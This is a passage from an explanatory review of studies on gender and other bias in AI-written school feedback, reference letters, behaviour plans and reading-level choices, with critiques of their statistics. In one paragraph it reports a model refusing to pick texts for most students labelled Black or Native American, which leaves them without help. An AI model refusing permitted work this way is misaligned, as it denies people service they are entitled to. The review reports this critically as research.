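Swapping gendered words can also introduce errors into an essay. Changing "cowboys" to "cowgirls" makes the essay misreport the article the student was supposed to write about. The list of word pairs consists mainly of pronouns, family words and occupations, so an essay about a boy named Luke could end up calling him "she". A model that responds to such an error is not showing a bias against girls.

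Echoed words would also explain why the swap had almost the same effect on six models from four companies (0.26 to 0.29), while the effect of the prompt ranged from nothing to very large. A stereotype that all the models share could produce the same pattern, and the distances don't distinguish between these two explanations.

The contrast between the two directions is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Du and colleagues used different essays for each, so the essays with male words may have had more prominent ones. Swapping the gender words changes the subject of an essay that is all about cowboys, but if a student only once calls an article's author "she", the feedback will probably never mention the swapped word. Swapping words in both directions within essays on the same topic would have been a fairer comparison.

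The prompt experiment changes the student's name and type of school along with gender. GPT-4o mini's comments for Emily were further from those for Alex than from those for John, which would be strange if the comments depended only on how male or female the student seemed. Any change of name or school may shift the comments somewhat, and comments that greet the student by name will differ for that reason alone. Comparing John with another boy from another boys' school would show how much of the shift is unrelated to gender.

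### The repeat-run check

To measure ordinary variation, Du and colleagues had each model comment a second time on the 300 unaltered essays containing male words. They report a marginally significant difference between the runs for two models, but their results show p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 for three (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B). Since nothing had changed between the runs, a sound test would very rarely find a significant difference for three of six models.

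Random variation between runs is far too small to explain the main result. Repeat runs differed by at most 0.0003, while changing male words to female ones produced differences of 0.0075 to 0.0107. But there was no repeat run for the essays with female words or for the prompts about John, Emily and Alex.

The distances are odd. Du and colleagues say they compared each comment with the other comment on the same essay. Two comments on one essay about Venus should be much more alike than a comment about Venus and a comment about driverless cars. Yet the average distance between GPT-5 mini's repeat runs was 0.1610, and shuffling the comments among different essays only raised it to 0.1612. The two figures were just as close for the other models.

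The most likely explanation is that the calculation compared the two groups as wholes, not essay by essay. If so, the test can still detect a shift in the same direction across many essays, as it seems to have done for the male-to-female swap, but it would miss changes that differ in direction from essay to essay. The finding that female-to-male swaps had no effect is therefore weaker than it looks.

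### Tone and choice

Du and colleagues also examined the text of the comments, using 50 samples per group from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They chose the samples from comments whose embeddings already separated by gender, so the samples probably exaggerate the typical difference.

Comments for students with female cues were more personal. GPT-4o mini used first-person words such as "I" 0.16 times per 100 words for Emily and 0.08 times for John. In 300-word comments, that is roughly one such word in every second comment for Emily and every fourth for John. Llama 3 8B used "you" and "your" 8.54 times per 100 words before the swap to female words and 15.78 times after it.

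The second difference is large, but it may reflect whom the feedback addresses rather than how warm it is. In the examples, Llama 3 8B seems to have addressed the teacher when responding to an original essay ("The student demonstrates a basic understanding") and the student when responding to an altered one ("Your essay is a delightful and engaging account"). The prompt asked for help "generating feedback on students' writing" without specifying who would read it.

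Du and colleagues base their strongest conclusion on how the models gave advice. They counted phrases that leave the student a choice, such as "you could explore", and phrases that don't, such as "you must". They report that GPT-4o mini gave John more choice and Emily more instructions, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". They warn that models might coach boys towards independence and girls towards compliance.

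The scores for John and Emily are much too close to show that feedback changes with the student's gender. On support for the student's choice, GPT-4o mini scored 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, the student with no stated gender. Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's. Du and colleagues give no margin of error, but if each comment had 300 words, the 0.9 gap between John and Emily would be less than two standard errors even if every word were independent evidence, which words in the same comment are not. The gap in academic vocabulary, which made up 5.4 percent of the words for John and 5.1 percent for Emily, would also be less than two standard errors.

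### Newer tests

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on models released in 2026. The closest later study, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), is about tutoring rather than essays. It had five models, including GPT-5 mini, tutor a simulated student through problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutor's prompt stated the student's gender, first language, immigration background or family income. Another model judged each of the tutor's turns, for example on whether it identified the student's mistake, gave a usable next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone. This comes much closer to measuring the quality of advice than counting words or measuring distances does. The judging model agreed with human annotators on at least 79 percent of a sample of 180 turns.

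Zhao and colleagues measured gaps on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means one group always did better, and treated 0.10 as the point where a gap matters in practice. The largest gaps, up to 0.28, were for first language and immigration. Gender gaps were smaller, which fits the ranking in Tan and colleagues' results.

The scale ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether girls or boys got the better tutoring. Chance differences also can't cancel out, which keeps the average above zero. GPT-5 mini worked through only 150 problems in physics and 150 in chemistry, so chance alone would produce a typical gap of at least 0.07, and a gender gap near 0.10 for that model is weak evidence of a real difference.

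Names had weaker effects than labels for GPT-5 mini, but not for every model. Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to stated traits but showed a gap of 0.205 when the students' names differed in both gender and ethnicity. A school therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't respond to the word "female" won't respond to a name.

### Warmer comments, but not clearly more controlling ones

Tan and colleagues and Du and colleagues both found that comments to girls were more personal and emotional, while comments to boys stuck more closely to the text and the task. Comments to girls used "I" and "you" more, showed more enthusiasm and paid more attention to the writer's feelings or character. The two studies used different essays, cues and methods, and their model families only partly overlapped, so their agreement makes the difference in tone fairly believable, at least for models from 2023 to 2025.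 However, each study has flaws that inflate the difference.

The studies differ on whether girls or boys got more tentative advice from the models. In the comments Tan and colleagues studied, girls saw more of the hedges "consider" and "may", whereas boys were told to "try". The reverse was true in Du and colleagues' samples, where boys got the optional phrasing and girls got the instructions.

Tan and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point. Their gender comparison used 2,400 sets of comments for each label and counted a word only if it stood out in at least two models. Du and colleagues' result rests on a gap of 0.9 per 100 words in one model's selected samples. Some of the conflict may come from how researchers classify words. "Consider adding an example" is grammatically a command, but most students would take it as a suggestion, and "try adding an example" could count as either.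 Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same comment gave the student a choice.

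## Does different feedback harm students?

Nobody has shown that girls learn less because AI models write them warmer comments. No published trial appears to have measured learning separately for girls and boys after AI feedback. The argument for harm is a chain of steps, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on human feedback:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model praises a girl more and criticises her less | Fairly good for warmer praise in models from 2023 to 2025, weak for less criticism |
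| She revises less, or comes to doubt her ability | Indirect, mostly from experiments with Black students |
| Her writing improves less | Concrete advice goes with better revisions, but nobody has tested whether AI gives girls less of it |

### Kinder comments to women

People also give women warmer feedback. For *A Bias Toward Kindness Goals in Performance Feedback to Women (vs. Men)*, Jampol, Rattan and Wolf studied feedback on 423 MBA students from 4,842 supervisors, mentors, peers and subordinates. The comments to women had a more positive tone, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews*. The raters also said kindness mattered more when writing to a woman, but they gave candour about the same priority for women and men.

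In some of a series of five experiments with 1,589 people, participants imagined giving feedback to an underperforming employee called either Sarah or Andrew. They put more weight on being kind to Sarah, but did not rate her as less competent or more in need of protection. This suggests that warmth towards women need not come from a low opinion of their ability. A warm comment can also still contain all the necessary criticism. The researchers suggest that extra kindness could obscure honest criticism and slow women's learning, and that harsher feedback could harm men, but they tested neither idea.

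Positive comments can also be vague. *Analysis of narrative assessments of internal medicine resident performance* found that comments on women training as doctors were more positive but less specific than comments on men with the same ratings. But the evidence is mixed. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* found no significant gender difference in the tone of supervisors' comments on medical trainees.

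### Praise for minority students

The terms "positive feedback bias" and "feedback withholding" come from research on race. In a 2012 study led by the psychologist Kent Harber, 113 white teachers commented on a poorly written essay that they believed was by a Black, Latino or white student who would read their comments. According to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Latino. When they thought the student was Black, only teachers who lacked support from colleagues and administrators did so.

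In *The feedback withholding bias*, Croft and Schmader (2012) linked withheld criticism to evaluators' fear of appearing racist. In two experiments, participants highlighted good and bad writing in essays supposedly written by a white or a minority student. A language model has no reputation to protect, but it could have learned from people to withhold criticism in the same way.

Neither study measured whether the bias harmed students, because the students were fictional. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, call withheld criticism "a huge disservice to students" because it deprives them of a chance to improve. Their claim is plausible but still needs testing.

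### Criticism with high expectations

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) studied how real students revised their essays after criticism. Forty-four seventh-graders, half Black and half white, wrote about a personal hero, and their white teachers criticised the drafts as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting. The neutral note said only that the comments were there to give the student feedback. The other said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them, an approach known as wise feedback.

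| Students who handed in a revision | Neutral note | High expectations note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 27% | 64% |
| White students | 64% | 82% |

Adjusted for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, the figures for Black students were 17 and 71 percent, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The unadjusted figures were three students out of eleven and seven out of eleven, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

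The next year, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new students, who all had to revise. Black students' second drafts averaged 11.9 out of 15 if they received the high-expectations note and 9.5 if they received the neutral one. Across both races, students who received the high-expectations note made more than twice as many of the corrections their teachers had suggested. The effects did not differ significantly between girls and boys, but with such small groups, a real difference could easily go undetected.

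These results support the harm argument less than they might seem to, because every student received criticism and the experiments varied only the note explaining it. The note that worked was encouraging. Ordinary praise seems to work less well. In earlier laboratory experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross, Black college students responded no better to criticism when praise came first, but responded better when the criticism came with high standards and an assurance that they could meet them.

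Wise feedback doesn't always help. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* tested it on 94 undergraduates and did not reproduce the benefit. These students may already have trusted their instructors, which could explain the result because Yeager and colleagues found the largest effects among Black students who distrusted their school.

The words "love" and "wonderful" that AI models write to girls are closer to ordinary praise than to wise feedback. Black students may have had a particular reason to be wary of a white teacher's criticism, and it is unclear whether girls are as wary of criticism from an AI model.

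### Do kind words hide the faults?

*Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) tested more of the chain in one experiment. In August 2022, 847 adults in the UK each wrote a short essay about a picture. Ten people graded each essay from 1 to 5, but the writers who got feedback saw only one grader's comments and none of the grades. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to rate the tone of the comments.

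Graders were kinder in feedback the writer would see than in confidential comments. Their feedback on essays graded 2 was about as positive as their confidential comments on essays graded 3. Writers allowed for this, lowering their expectations when the hidden grade was worse than they had predicted. Women and men did so about equally. Women received no kinder feedback than men for essays with similar grades.

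In one group, 188 writers could revise their essays after reading the feedback, and 37 percent did. The tone of the comments did not predict who revised. Revised essays gained 0.18 points on average, with similar gains for women and men. More concrete advice went with larger gains, about 0.13 points for each standard deviation of concreteness. Losing specific suggestions may therefore matter more than gaining compliments. However, this is only a correlation, and the advice may not have caused the larger gains, because some essays may be easier both to advise on and to improve.

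Students could find it harder than adults do to discount an AI model's praise, because adults have years of practice at discounting polite comments. A girl also can't tell that a model gives her kinder feedback than it gives a boy in her class. If she discounts the praise only as much as he does, she will think her essay is better than it is. The error would probably be small, though, because the feedback differs by about two words in 200.

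### The case for encouragement

Criticism can also hinder learning. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,306 people. Three of the experiments confirmed earlier findings that people pay less attention and learn less after hearing that they have failed. In *Relative Performance Feedback and the Effects of Being Above Average* (2022), Brade, Himmler and Jäckle told first-year students how their results compared with those of other students. This improved later performance only for students who learned that they were above average, and a second experiment gave the same result. The feedback was accurate, so the finding does not justify inflated praise.

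Encouragement may matter more to women. *Positive Feedback as a Lever to Boost Students' STEM Outcomes* (2024) argues that women in science and engineering may be especially alert to signs of whether they belong. In the experiment by Benoît and colleagues, women underestimated their grades by 0.27 points on average, while men's estimates were about right.

They also let 377 writers choose between a lottery and a bonus that depended on their essay's rank. Women whose feedback was one standard deviation more positive were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the bonus than other women who expected the same grade. Among men, the difference was 6 points. The gap between women and men could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that warm feedback discourages women.

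Trials of AI feedback have found benefits overall. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that AI feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations and motivation for future writing by 0.36 among 459 tenth-graders learning English. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which covered 1,366 essays, found that students revised better when teaching assistants had AI suggestions to draw on, and that the gains were larger when the assistants adopted more of the suggestions. These averages do not show whether warmer or plainer comments work better, or for which students.

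A trial could settle this by randomly assigning students to receive comments that a model had written for a student labeled "female", labeled "male" or not labeled. Researchers would then compare the students' revisions and a later essay written without help. If the whole benefit of AI feedback is 0.19 standard deviations, the difference between two versions might be 0.05 or less. The trial would need about 6,300 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

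### Bias in students' own writing

Students may also carry a model's stereotypes into their own work. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the main feedback experiment. To bias the model, one prompt described men as naturally ambitious and women as naturally supportive, and told it to suggest stereotyped jobs. A second prompt told it to ignore gender stereotypes.

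The researchers first tested the model on its own by having it write 1,600 career plans for invented graduates. Then 123 university students each wrote one plan for an invented graduate, using the biased model, the neutral model or no AI. The graduates' biographies were identical except for the name and pronouns. A separate program counted "agentic" sentences, which describe ambition, independence or achievement.

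| Who wrote the plans | Agentic sentences, male graduate | Agentic sentences, female graduate | Plans with a job stereotyped for the graduate's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral prompt | 61% | 59% | 35% |
| Model alone, biased prompt | 63% | 29% | 74% |
| Students without AI | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Students with neutral model | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Students with biased model | 72% | 48% | 71% |

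The biased model clearly affected the students' plans, mainly by making the plans about women less agentic. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual. The comparison with unaided students is less certain than the one with the neutral group. The gap between plans for men and women was 12 percentage points without AI and 24 with the biased model, but the groups were small enough that the increase could be due to chance.

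Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes this way. But their experiment measured the students' text, not their beliefs, confidence or learning. Students could ask the model for a draft and edit it, so some of the bias may be the model's wording. They were also writing about someone else, not themselves.

Neither prompt resembles ordinary use, since one required stereotypes and the other prohibited them. Hossain and colleagues also describe an earlier study of AI help with peer review in German, which found no gender bias in the AI's suggestions or the students' text. Whether students pick up bias probably depends on how biased the assistant is, and the shifts in ordinary AI feedback are much smaller than the one these researchers created.

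### Adapting to a student or stereotyping her

Personalised feedback is supposed to differ between students. Tan accepts that a teacher might reasonably start with encouragement for one student and grammar for another, but objects that a model applies the same pattern to everyone with a given label. The Hechinger Report asks where helpful personalisation becomes stereotyping.

Adapting feedback to information about a student is reasonable to try if the information reveals a need that the essay alone does not, and if the comments still cover the essay's most important faults. Only a trial can show whether the change helps.

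"Has a learning disability" partly meets the first condition, because it can indicate a real need for support but covers students with very different needs. A note that a student works best with one correction at a time would be far more useful. Shorter comments in plain language could then meet the second condition, as long as they still identified a missing argument. But the models Tan studied told these students to make their own writing "shorter" and "easier", which lowers the goal for the essay when the student may only need a different way to reach it.

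Knowing that a student is female fails the first condition, because it reveals almost nothing about what a particular essay or writer needs. Benoît and colleagues offer the best counterargument, suggesting that feedback should arguably differ by gender because women tend to underrate their work. But women's and men's errors in rating their own work differed by only a third of a point on average, which is a poor guide to any one student. A teacher could instead ask all students to predict their marks and tell those who guessed too low that their work is better than they think.

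## Gender in learner profiles and reference letters

Teachers in the UK use AI far more for pupil reports than for marking. Reports, reference letters and behaviour plans describe the student rather than a piece of work. The evidence on gender in these profiles is thinner and less consistent than for essay comments. A 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote clearly different reference letters for women and men, but which gender came across as more accomplished depended on how the request was worded. A small test of a 2025 version found no reliable difference. Tests of other kinds of profile provide more evidence about race, income and disability than about gender.

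### Who led the group?

Researchers are building tools that identify leaders from records of group work. *Measuring Leadership within a Computational Psychometrics Framework*, presented in April 2026, describes one for university students. The tool uses language models to find leadership behaviour in students' conversations and on-screen actions. It is based on the theory that a leader is someone who claims the role and whose teammates grant it.

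Such a tool could easily favour one gender's style of leading. Choi and Nixon (2025) tested how GPT-4o identifies leaders in student group work and found that it linked men with assertive leadership and women with communal leadership, which centres on cooperation and care for others. This link may reflect real behaviour, if the men in a group gave more orders. Or the model may label "let's move on to the budget" as assertive when Daniel writes it and as communal when Emily does. Swapping the names in the same transcript would show whether they affect the label.

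Simulated students show a similar pattern. *FairMonitor* (2024) had language models act out 100 elections for a class committee, and the results leaned towards male leaders. The simulated boys often made strategic decisions, while the girls more often looked after team cohesion. No real students took part, so real differences in behaviour can't explain the pattern. But inventing a class election is quite different from reading a transcript, and a model that shows this stereotype in the first task may not show it in the second.

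### Coding what students write to each other

To score teamwork from a group chat, someone first has to sort each message into a category, which researchers call coding. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, by Hao, Cui and colleagues at ETS (2025), tests whether GPT-4o codes women's and men's messages equally well. The messages came from teams of four who negotiated the plan for a fundraising event, chose an apartment or worked out which numbers a set of letters stood for. The researchers recruited the 431 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, not from a class.

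GPT-4o and two trained people each sorted 8,479 messages into five categories: maintaining communication, staying on task, eliciting information, sharing information and acknowledging others. The prompt explained the categories and gave about ten examples of each. It did not include the participants' gender, so any gender effect could only have come from the messages.

Agreement was nearly the same for both genders. This table uses ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally serious because the categories have no order:

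| Messages written by | Two people | GPT-4o and the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.679 | 0.685 |
| Men | 0.647 | 0.654 |

A regression that accounted for people writing many messages and working in teams also found no significant gender effect. The estimate is fairly precise. If GPT-4o agreed with the expert on about three-quarters of messages, the margin of error would range from agreement at most 3 or 4 percentage points lower for women than for men to about 1 point higher.

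This is good evidence that GPT-4o was about as accurate for women as for men, but it could still make different kinds of errors for each, which is the bias that matters most here. Suppose women and men each write 100 messages, and the model codes 75 of each correctly. It puts the other 25 from men under "staying on task", which includes steering the team, and the other 25 from women under "maintaining communication", which includes greetings and emotional responses. The agreement rates are identical, but a leadership score based on steering would credit the men with 25 extra messages. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing individual categories would reveal more, but they had too few messages in each to do so reliably. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Choi and Nixon's.

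The results for race were less even. In the negotiation task, GPT-4o's kappa with the expert was 0.605 for White participants and 0.435 for Black participants, while the two human coders agreed about equally well for both groups (0.488 and 0.466). GPT-4o did about as well for Black participants as a second person would, so Hao and colleagues argue that this is not a bias against them. But a school using these codes would still get better information about its White students. The task included only 253 messages from Black participants, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

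### Reference letters from a name alone

The most thorough test of AI reference letters is *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024), which used the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2023, running on GPT-3.5. Research assistants requested six letters, each with a different prompt, for each of the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the US over the last century. They started a new session for every letter. Another 200 letters, half for James and half for Mary, brought the total to 1,400.

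The prompts were very short, such as "Write a letter of recommendation for [name] for a research position", and none gave any facts about the person. ChatGPT therefore had to invent the achievements as well as the wording. In letters for the same early career award, it credited Nicholas with "groundbreaking discoveries" and technical expertise, and praised Abigail for humility and "willingness to help others".

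Software called LIWC then calculated what share of each letter's words belonged to various lists. The researchers added lists of their own, including one of agentic words, such as "leader" and "excel", and one of communal words, such as "conscientious". Earlier studies of human-written letters had found more agentic words for men and more communal words for women. ChatGPT's letters followed that pattern only some of the time:

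| Letter for | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No difference | No difference |
| A research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| An early career award | More for men | No difference |
| An award for an outstanding biological scientist | More for women | More for women |
| A kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| An award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | More for women | More for women |
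| An early career award, James and Mary only | More for Mary | More for Mary |

The communal result is more consistent than the agentic one, since every difference was in the same direction. The agentic result reversed twice when the researchers made an award's title longer and more specific. It also reversed for James and Mary, even though their letters used the same prompt as the early career letters for all 200 names. Testing only James and Mary would have suggested that ChatGPT describes women as more agentic than men.

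Letters for Mary also varied more than letters for James on six measures, including agentic language. So even if women's letters were as strong as men's on average, a woman would be more likely to get an unusually weak or strong one.

### A newer model and fuller prompts

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, repeated the exercise in October 2025 with ChatGPT-5.0. They wrote 30 descriptions of a mentor's relationship with an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery, where about 8 percent of practising US surgeons are women. ChatGPT wrote two letters from each description, one for "Hannah" and one for "Eric".

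The letters averaged 310 words for Hannah and 305 for Eric, which was not a significant difference. The letters also did not differ on LIWC's four broad measures, which are analytical thinking, authenticity, positive tone and "clout" (confidence and status). Agentic words made up 2.1 percent of Hannah's letters and 2.2 percent of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.9 percent of both.

Hannah's letters did differ in three narrower categories. They had more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "has", and words about communication. In a letter of about 300 words, the differences come to roughly two pronouns, one or two auxiliary verbs and less than one word about communication.

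Mao and colleagues call these differences "nuanced and systematic", but the evidence for "systematic" is weak. They tested 30 measures, not counting the two lists of gendered words that served as controls, and did not adjust for the number of tests. If gender had no effect and the measures were independent, three or more would be significant by chance about one time in five. None of the three significant differences would remain so under the correction that Kaplan and colleagues applied to their own results.

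Mao and colleagues ran a second test, which makes the differences look even more like chance. They used the same 30 descriptions but called every applicant "Alex" and changed only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared. Women's letters now had more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable", but in the first test Hannah's and Eric's letters had almost equal shares of those words.

Pronoun use might also explain Kaplan and colleagues' most consistent findings about the 2023 letters. Women's letters scored higher on clout and on "social referents", which they illustrate with "family" and "friend". They suggest that the higher clout scores reflect a paternalistic tone. But social referents made up about a tenth of the words in Mao and colleagues' letters, far too many to be mostly words for family and friends. The category evidently also counts "she" and "he", and it feeds into the clout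 score. If ChatGPT wrote "she" where it would have repeated a man's name, a woman's letter would score higher on both measures without being any more paternalistic.

### Why the letters disagree

A language model writes one word at a time, and everything in the prompt affects how likely each next word is. A name changes these probabilities slightly, and so does an award title. The title "Compassionate colleague" makes caring words more likely in every letter, which can strengthen, hide or reverse the effect of the name. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that prompt length mattered too, but their longer prompts also differed in content, so they could not separate the effect of length from that of content.

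The amount of information in the prompt probably matters more. Given only the name Abigail and an award, a model has little to draw on except what it associates with them. If a teacher adds that Abigail led the robotics team and won a regional prize, the model has something specific to write about. Mao and colleagues' fuller prompts may explain their smaller differences as well as the newer model does. The two studies also differed in profession, names and sample size, so nobody can tell which mattered. With 30 pairs of letters, Mao and colleagues could reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

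For a teacher, the riskiest letter is therefore one requested with a one-line prompt. It would be a poor reference even without gender bias, because its contents would be made up. AI letters are also so uniformly glowing that Kaplan and colleagues dropped their measure of positive tone, since nearly every letter had the maximum score. This leaves readers with little besides specific achievements to tell applicants apart, so replacing an achievement with a compliment could do more harm than one would expect from the word counts.

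### Choosing how hard an explanation should be

A model can also profile a student without describing them, by choosing easier or harder material. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, using 27 labels covering race, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. Their main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024.

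In the first task, the model received explanations of one subject at several levels of difficulty and had to pick the best one for a student described by a label, such as "a female student". The largest set of texts came from a website for English learners that publishes each news story at three levels. In the second task, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the explanation's US school grade level with three readability formulas. Both tasks gave the model no other information about the student, so it had to either guess the student's "experience and prior knowledge" from the label or ignore it.

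GPT-4o chose significantly easier news stories for female students than for male students. Gemini and Llama generally leaned the other way, both when choosing texts and when writing them. The explanations GPT-4o wrote showed mixed results for gender. The models therefore showed no general tendency to give girls easier work, but a school that used only GPT-4o to select reading material could have given girls easier texts than boys.

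The texts a model chooses may also be a poor measure of how it rates a student's ability. Many of the models gave students labelled "expert" easier texts than the researchers expected. Written explanations matched the student's level better, at about grade 7 for a child, grade 13 for a college student and grade 20 for an expert. But readability formulas measure the language of an explanation, not the difficulty of its ideas, so a short, plain account of quantum physics could score as easy.

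Weissburg and colleagues report the least bias for gender and race and the most for income and disability. That order resembles the results for essay comments, where gender also had the smallest effect, but their method gives it only weak support. They convert each label's average level into a standardised score:

score = (label's average − average for its group of labels) / standard deviation of the averages in that group

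The bias score for a trait is then the average size of these scores, or the distance between the highest and the lowest. Dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the gaps between labels are. Suppose a group had only two labels, and one model gave them average levels of 2.0 and 2.1 while another gave them 1.0 and 3.0. As the paper writes the formula, both models would get scores of −1 and +1, even though the second model's gap is twenty times larger. With more labels, doubling every gap would still not change the scores. A school would learn more from the raw difference in grade levels.

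Some of the explanations contained plainer stereotypes. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with apples and oranges, but assumed a high-income student might be involved in international business. All three models often answered a student labelled Hispanic in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. Llama refused to choose a text more than 90 percent of the time for students labelled Black or Native American, and less than 20 percent of the time for any other label. Even if these refusals were meant to avoid stereotyping, they would leave those students without an explanation.

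### Behaviour plans

A behaviour plan sets out how staff should respond to a student who disrupts lessons, so a biased plan could affect how adults treat that student for months. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, tested two tools that write these plans, one from MagicSchool and one in Google Classroom that ran on Gemini. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the testers described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

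The testers concluded that the plans for students with Black-sounding names were more punitive. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for Annie, but "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Under Kareem's plan, staff were to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but the plan did not mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) explains that the test varied both race and gender, and that the report attributes the differences to both. But we can learn little about gender from the published examples. Annie and Lakeesha are both girls, so the contrast between them concerns race. Lakeesha and Kareem differ in gender, but one plan each is too little to compare. The test also had at most 25 plans per tool for each combination of race and gender. If a phrase appears in half of all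 plans, two groups of 25 will typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance.

Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the findings, but Google switched off the shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it investigated. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter students' names. Chalkbeat and Prothero give examples but no counts, so it is hard to judge who is right. The examples are a reasonable basis for a larger test, but weak evidence of gender bias in either product.

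Common Sense Media (2025) also objects that the tools lack the detailed knowledge of a student that such a plan requires, a problem that would remain even if they treated every name alike. Its guidance page, *AI Teacher Assistants*, advises against using AI for behaviour plans, special education plans or progress reports. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the school version of Gemini would still draft notices removing a student from school without having the necessary context.

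### Courses and careers

A small gender bias could have its longest effect in advice on courses and careers, because dropping mathematics at 16 closes off many degrees. The closest evidence comes from simulations. In *FairMonitor*, the profiles of simulated high school girls featured words such as "Drama" and "Cheerful", while the boys' profiles featured "Science" and "Mathematics". Those profiles show what the models associate with girls and boys, but not what the models would advise a girl with good grades in physics.

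The career plans in Hossain and colleagues' experiment are closer to real advice. Llama 3.3 still suggested a stereotyped job in about a third of the plans it wrote with the neutral prompt. But the plans were for people who had already finished their degrees, so they are weak evidence about advice on school subjects.

A direct test would give a model the same grades and interests under many girls' and boys' names, ask which courses each student should take next, and count how often it recommends advanced mathematics or physics. The test should include students whose grades don't clearly favor one subject, such as those who are good at both physics and English. A stereotype could affect the advice more for these students, because a model will probably recommend physics to anyone with top marks in it.

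### No correct answer to compare with

An auditor can compare an AI's mark, or its coding of a chat message, with a human's, but a reference letter has no such standard. One letter might stress a student's leadership and another the same student's kindness, and both could be accurate.

A teacher also sees only one version, so even a careful reader of Lakeesha's plan can't compare it with a plan for Annie. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Prothero that the plans for students with Black-sounding names looked "pretty good" individually, and that the pattern appeared only when the testers compared whole groups.

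Comparing the profiles of real students does not solve the problem, because real students do different things. *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations* (2022) examined comments that human supervisors wrote about medical students after their shifts. Words such as "families" and "kids" appeared in 18 percent of comments on women and 8 percent of comments on men. This gap could reflect a stereotype, but it could also arise if more of the women worked on children's wards. The supervisors used agentic adjectives equally often for both genders.

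An identity swap avoids this difficulty by keeping the student's record the same, but it measures only the effect of the label or name. If a teacher's notes call a girl "bossy" and a boy with the same habits "a natural leader", the model will build on those words whichever name is at the top. Both versions of the girl's report would be equally unfair, so the swap would not detect the bias.

A name-swap test should also use a better measure than word counts. Kaplan and colleagues' guidelines advise letter writers to avoid "hardworking", yet it may be the most accurate word for a particular pupil. An auditor could instead give the model ten facts about a student, including a prize, a leadership role and a weakness, and request the report under several girls' and boys' names. The auditor would then count the facts the model kept, softened or made up. The counts would show whether the model is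 more likely to omit a girl's prize than a boy's, though they would not identify the ideal report.

Whether a student passes or fails is not always a reliable check on a prediction, because the prediction can change the result. If a model forecasts that a girl will struggle in physics and her school steers her into another course, nobody finds out how she would have done. If the school gives her extra help and she passes, the forecast looks wrong even though it may have been useful.

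## Are AI markers more biased than teachers?

Existing research doesn't show whether AI markers are more biased than teachers. Economists who compare teachers' grades with anonymous test results usually find that the grades favour girls, often by more than the 0.06 standard deviations found for XLNet, a fine-tuned scorer. But teachers can also give credit for homework, effort and class discussion, which an AI marker given only an essay can't take into account. A fair comparison would need marks for the same essays from the students' own teachers, from people who don't know the writers and from an AI marker, with separate results for girls and boys.

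### How economists estimate teacher bias

Economists estimate gender bias in teachers' grades by comparing two marks for each student in the same subject. An outside examiner gives one for a test marked blind, and the student's own teacher gives the other. If girls do better relative to boys in the teachers' grades than in the blind test, the difference between the two gender gaps is the estimate of bias. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

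Terrier (2016), in *Boys Lag Behind*, applied it to 4,490 French pupils, aged about 11, in 35 middle schools, mostly in deprived areas. The blind marks came from a national test and the others from report cards. Terrier rescaled each set of marks to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Girls' lead over boys was then:

| | Blind test | Teachers' grades | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
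| Mathematics | -0.147 | 0.170 | 0.317 |
| French | 0.434 | 0.460 | 0.026 |

In mathematics, girls scored 0.147 standard deviations below boys on the blind test but 0.170 above them in teachers' report-card grades, so the estimated bias is 0.317 standard deviations in girls' favour. In French, girls led by nearly as much on the blind test as in teachers' grades, so the grades alone would greatly overstate the bias. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

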